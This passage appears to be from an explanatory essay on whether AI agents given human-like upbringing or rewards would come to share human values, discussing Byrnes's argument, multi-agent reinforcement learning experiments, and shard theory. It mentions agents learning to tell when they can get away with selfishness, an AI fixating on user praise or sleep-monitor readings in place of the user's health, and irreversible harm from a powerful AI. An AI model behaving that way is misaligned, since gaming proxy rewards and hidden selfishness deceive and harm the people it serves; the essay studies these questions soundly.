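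Live conversation with people would also make a human upbringing slow. An AI that could think and learn 1,000 times faster than a person could have 20 years of experience in about a week, but 5,000 hours of live conversation would alone take 30 weeks. Companies that left out these conversations would have a large advantage. Byrnes suggests that an AI might learn much of what it needs from watching videos, and that several copies could talk to different people at once and then combine what they had learned.

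Even an AI with human-like drives would not necessarily be safe. Byrnes argues that people already entrust the future to the next generation without knowing what that generation will value. A critic replied that this has been tolerable only because later generations could undo earlier mistakes, whereas a powerful AI might make irreversible ones.

### What the experiments suggest about rewards

Innate rewards had a large effect on how agents behaved. In several experiments, agents learned in the same way in the same world but had different rewards, and they ended up behaving very differently. In the river-cleaning game, adding a little guilt to the reward was enough to produce agents that cleaned regularly. In Cao and colleagues' negotiation game, only the agents that shared their rewards developed a useful language.

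The partners that agents trained with mattered too. Weis and colleagues got selfish agents to cooperate just by varying their partners, and the *Overcooked* agents that had trained only with copies of themselves had trouble working with people, even though they shared a reward with them. An AI might therefore need both suitable rewards and experience with people.

These results count against the claim that innate rewards hardly matter, at least for agents of this kind. They do not show what an agent with a long and varied life would come to value.

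### Were the worlds too poor and the agents too simple?

A defender of the argument could reply that we should not expect human values to emerge in simple worlds of buttons, berries and boxes. A child depends on others for years and talks with them about what they feel and why they act as they do. The simulated agents had no comparable relationships, and most could not have understood such a conversation.

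This reply is reasonable, but it needs to yield predictions. If richer lives lead to shared values, agents with different built-in rewards should become more alike as their society grows richer and they understand it better. They should also keep helping others when they know that helping no longer benefits them. Byrnes would instead expect the agents to learn the same facts about people but use those facts for different purposes, and to get better at telling when they could get away with selfishness.

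The evidence on more capable agents fits Byrnes's prediction somewhat better. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the apple-gathering game and more cooperative in the hunting game, so greater ability did not consistently make them kinder. But these worlds were very simple, and neither experiment made its agents depend on others for years.

The ability to reason might also change what a learner values. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later forum discussion, asks whether Turner and Pope's theory still holds now that researchers can read some of a model's reasoning. One reply says the theory describes the usual behaviour of people and current language models fairly well, but calls it dangerously incomplete as a guide to human-level AI based on language models. An agent with learned habits may behave quite differently once it starts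 to think about which ones it wants to keep.

Some experiments do suggest a possible mechanism to the defender. The agent that collected keys it no longer needed pursued a means to reward as if it were an end. A child who at first needs its parents for food might come to love them in a similar way, and so might an AI that depended on people. But the agent pursued keys because of how its designers had arranged the game. An AI rewarded for a user's health could become attached to the user, but it could also become attached to the user's praise or to good readings from the sleep monitor. If it kept learning, it might also lose any attachment that no longer led to reward.

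A clearer test would be to raise agents, without any human text, in a world where they depend on caregivers for a long time and learn to communicate with them. Some agents would get rewards only for food and safety, while others would also get social rewards. Once the agents had grown up, their caregivers would become old and unable to give anything back, and the agents would know this. If the agents without social rewards still gave up their food to feed the caregivers, that would be evidence that a shared life can create concern for others. If only the agents with social rewards did so, Byrnes's view would look much stronger.
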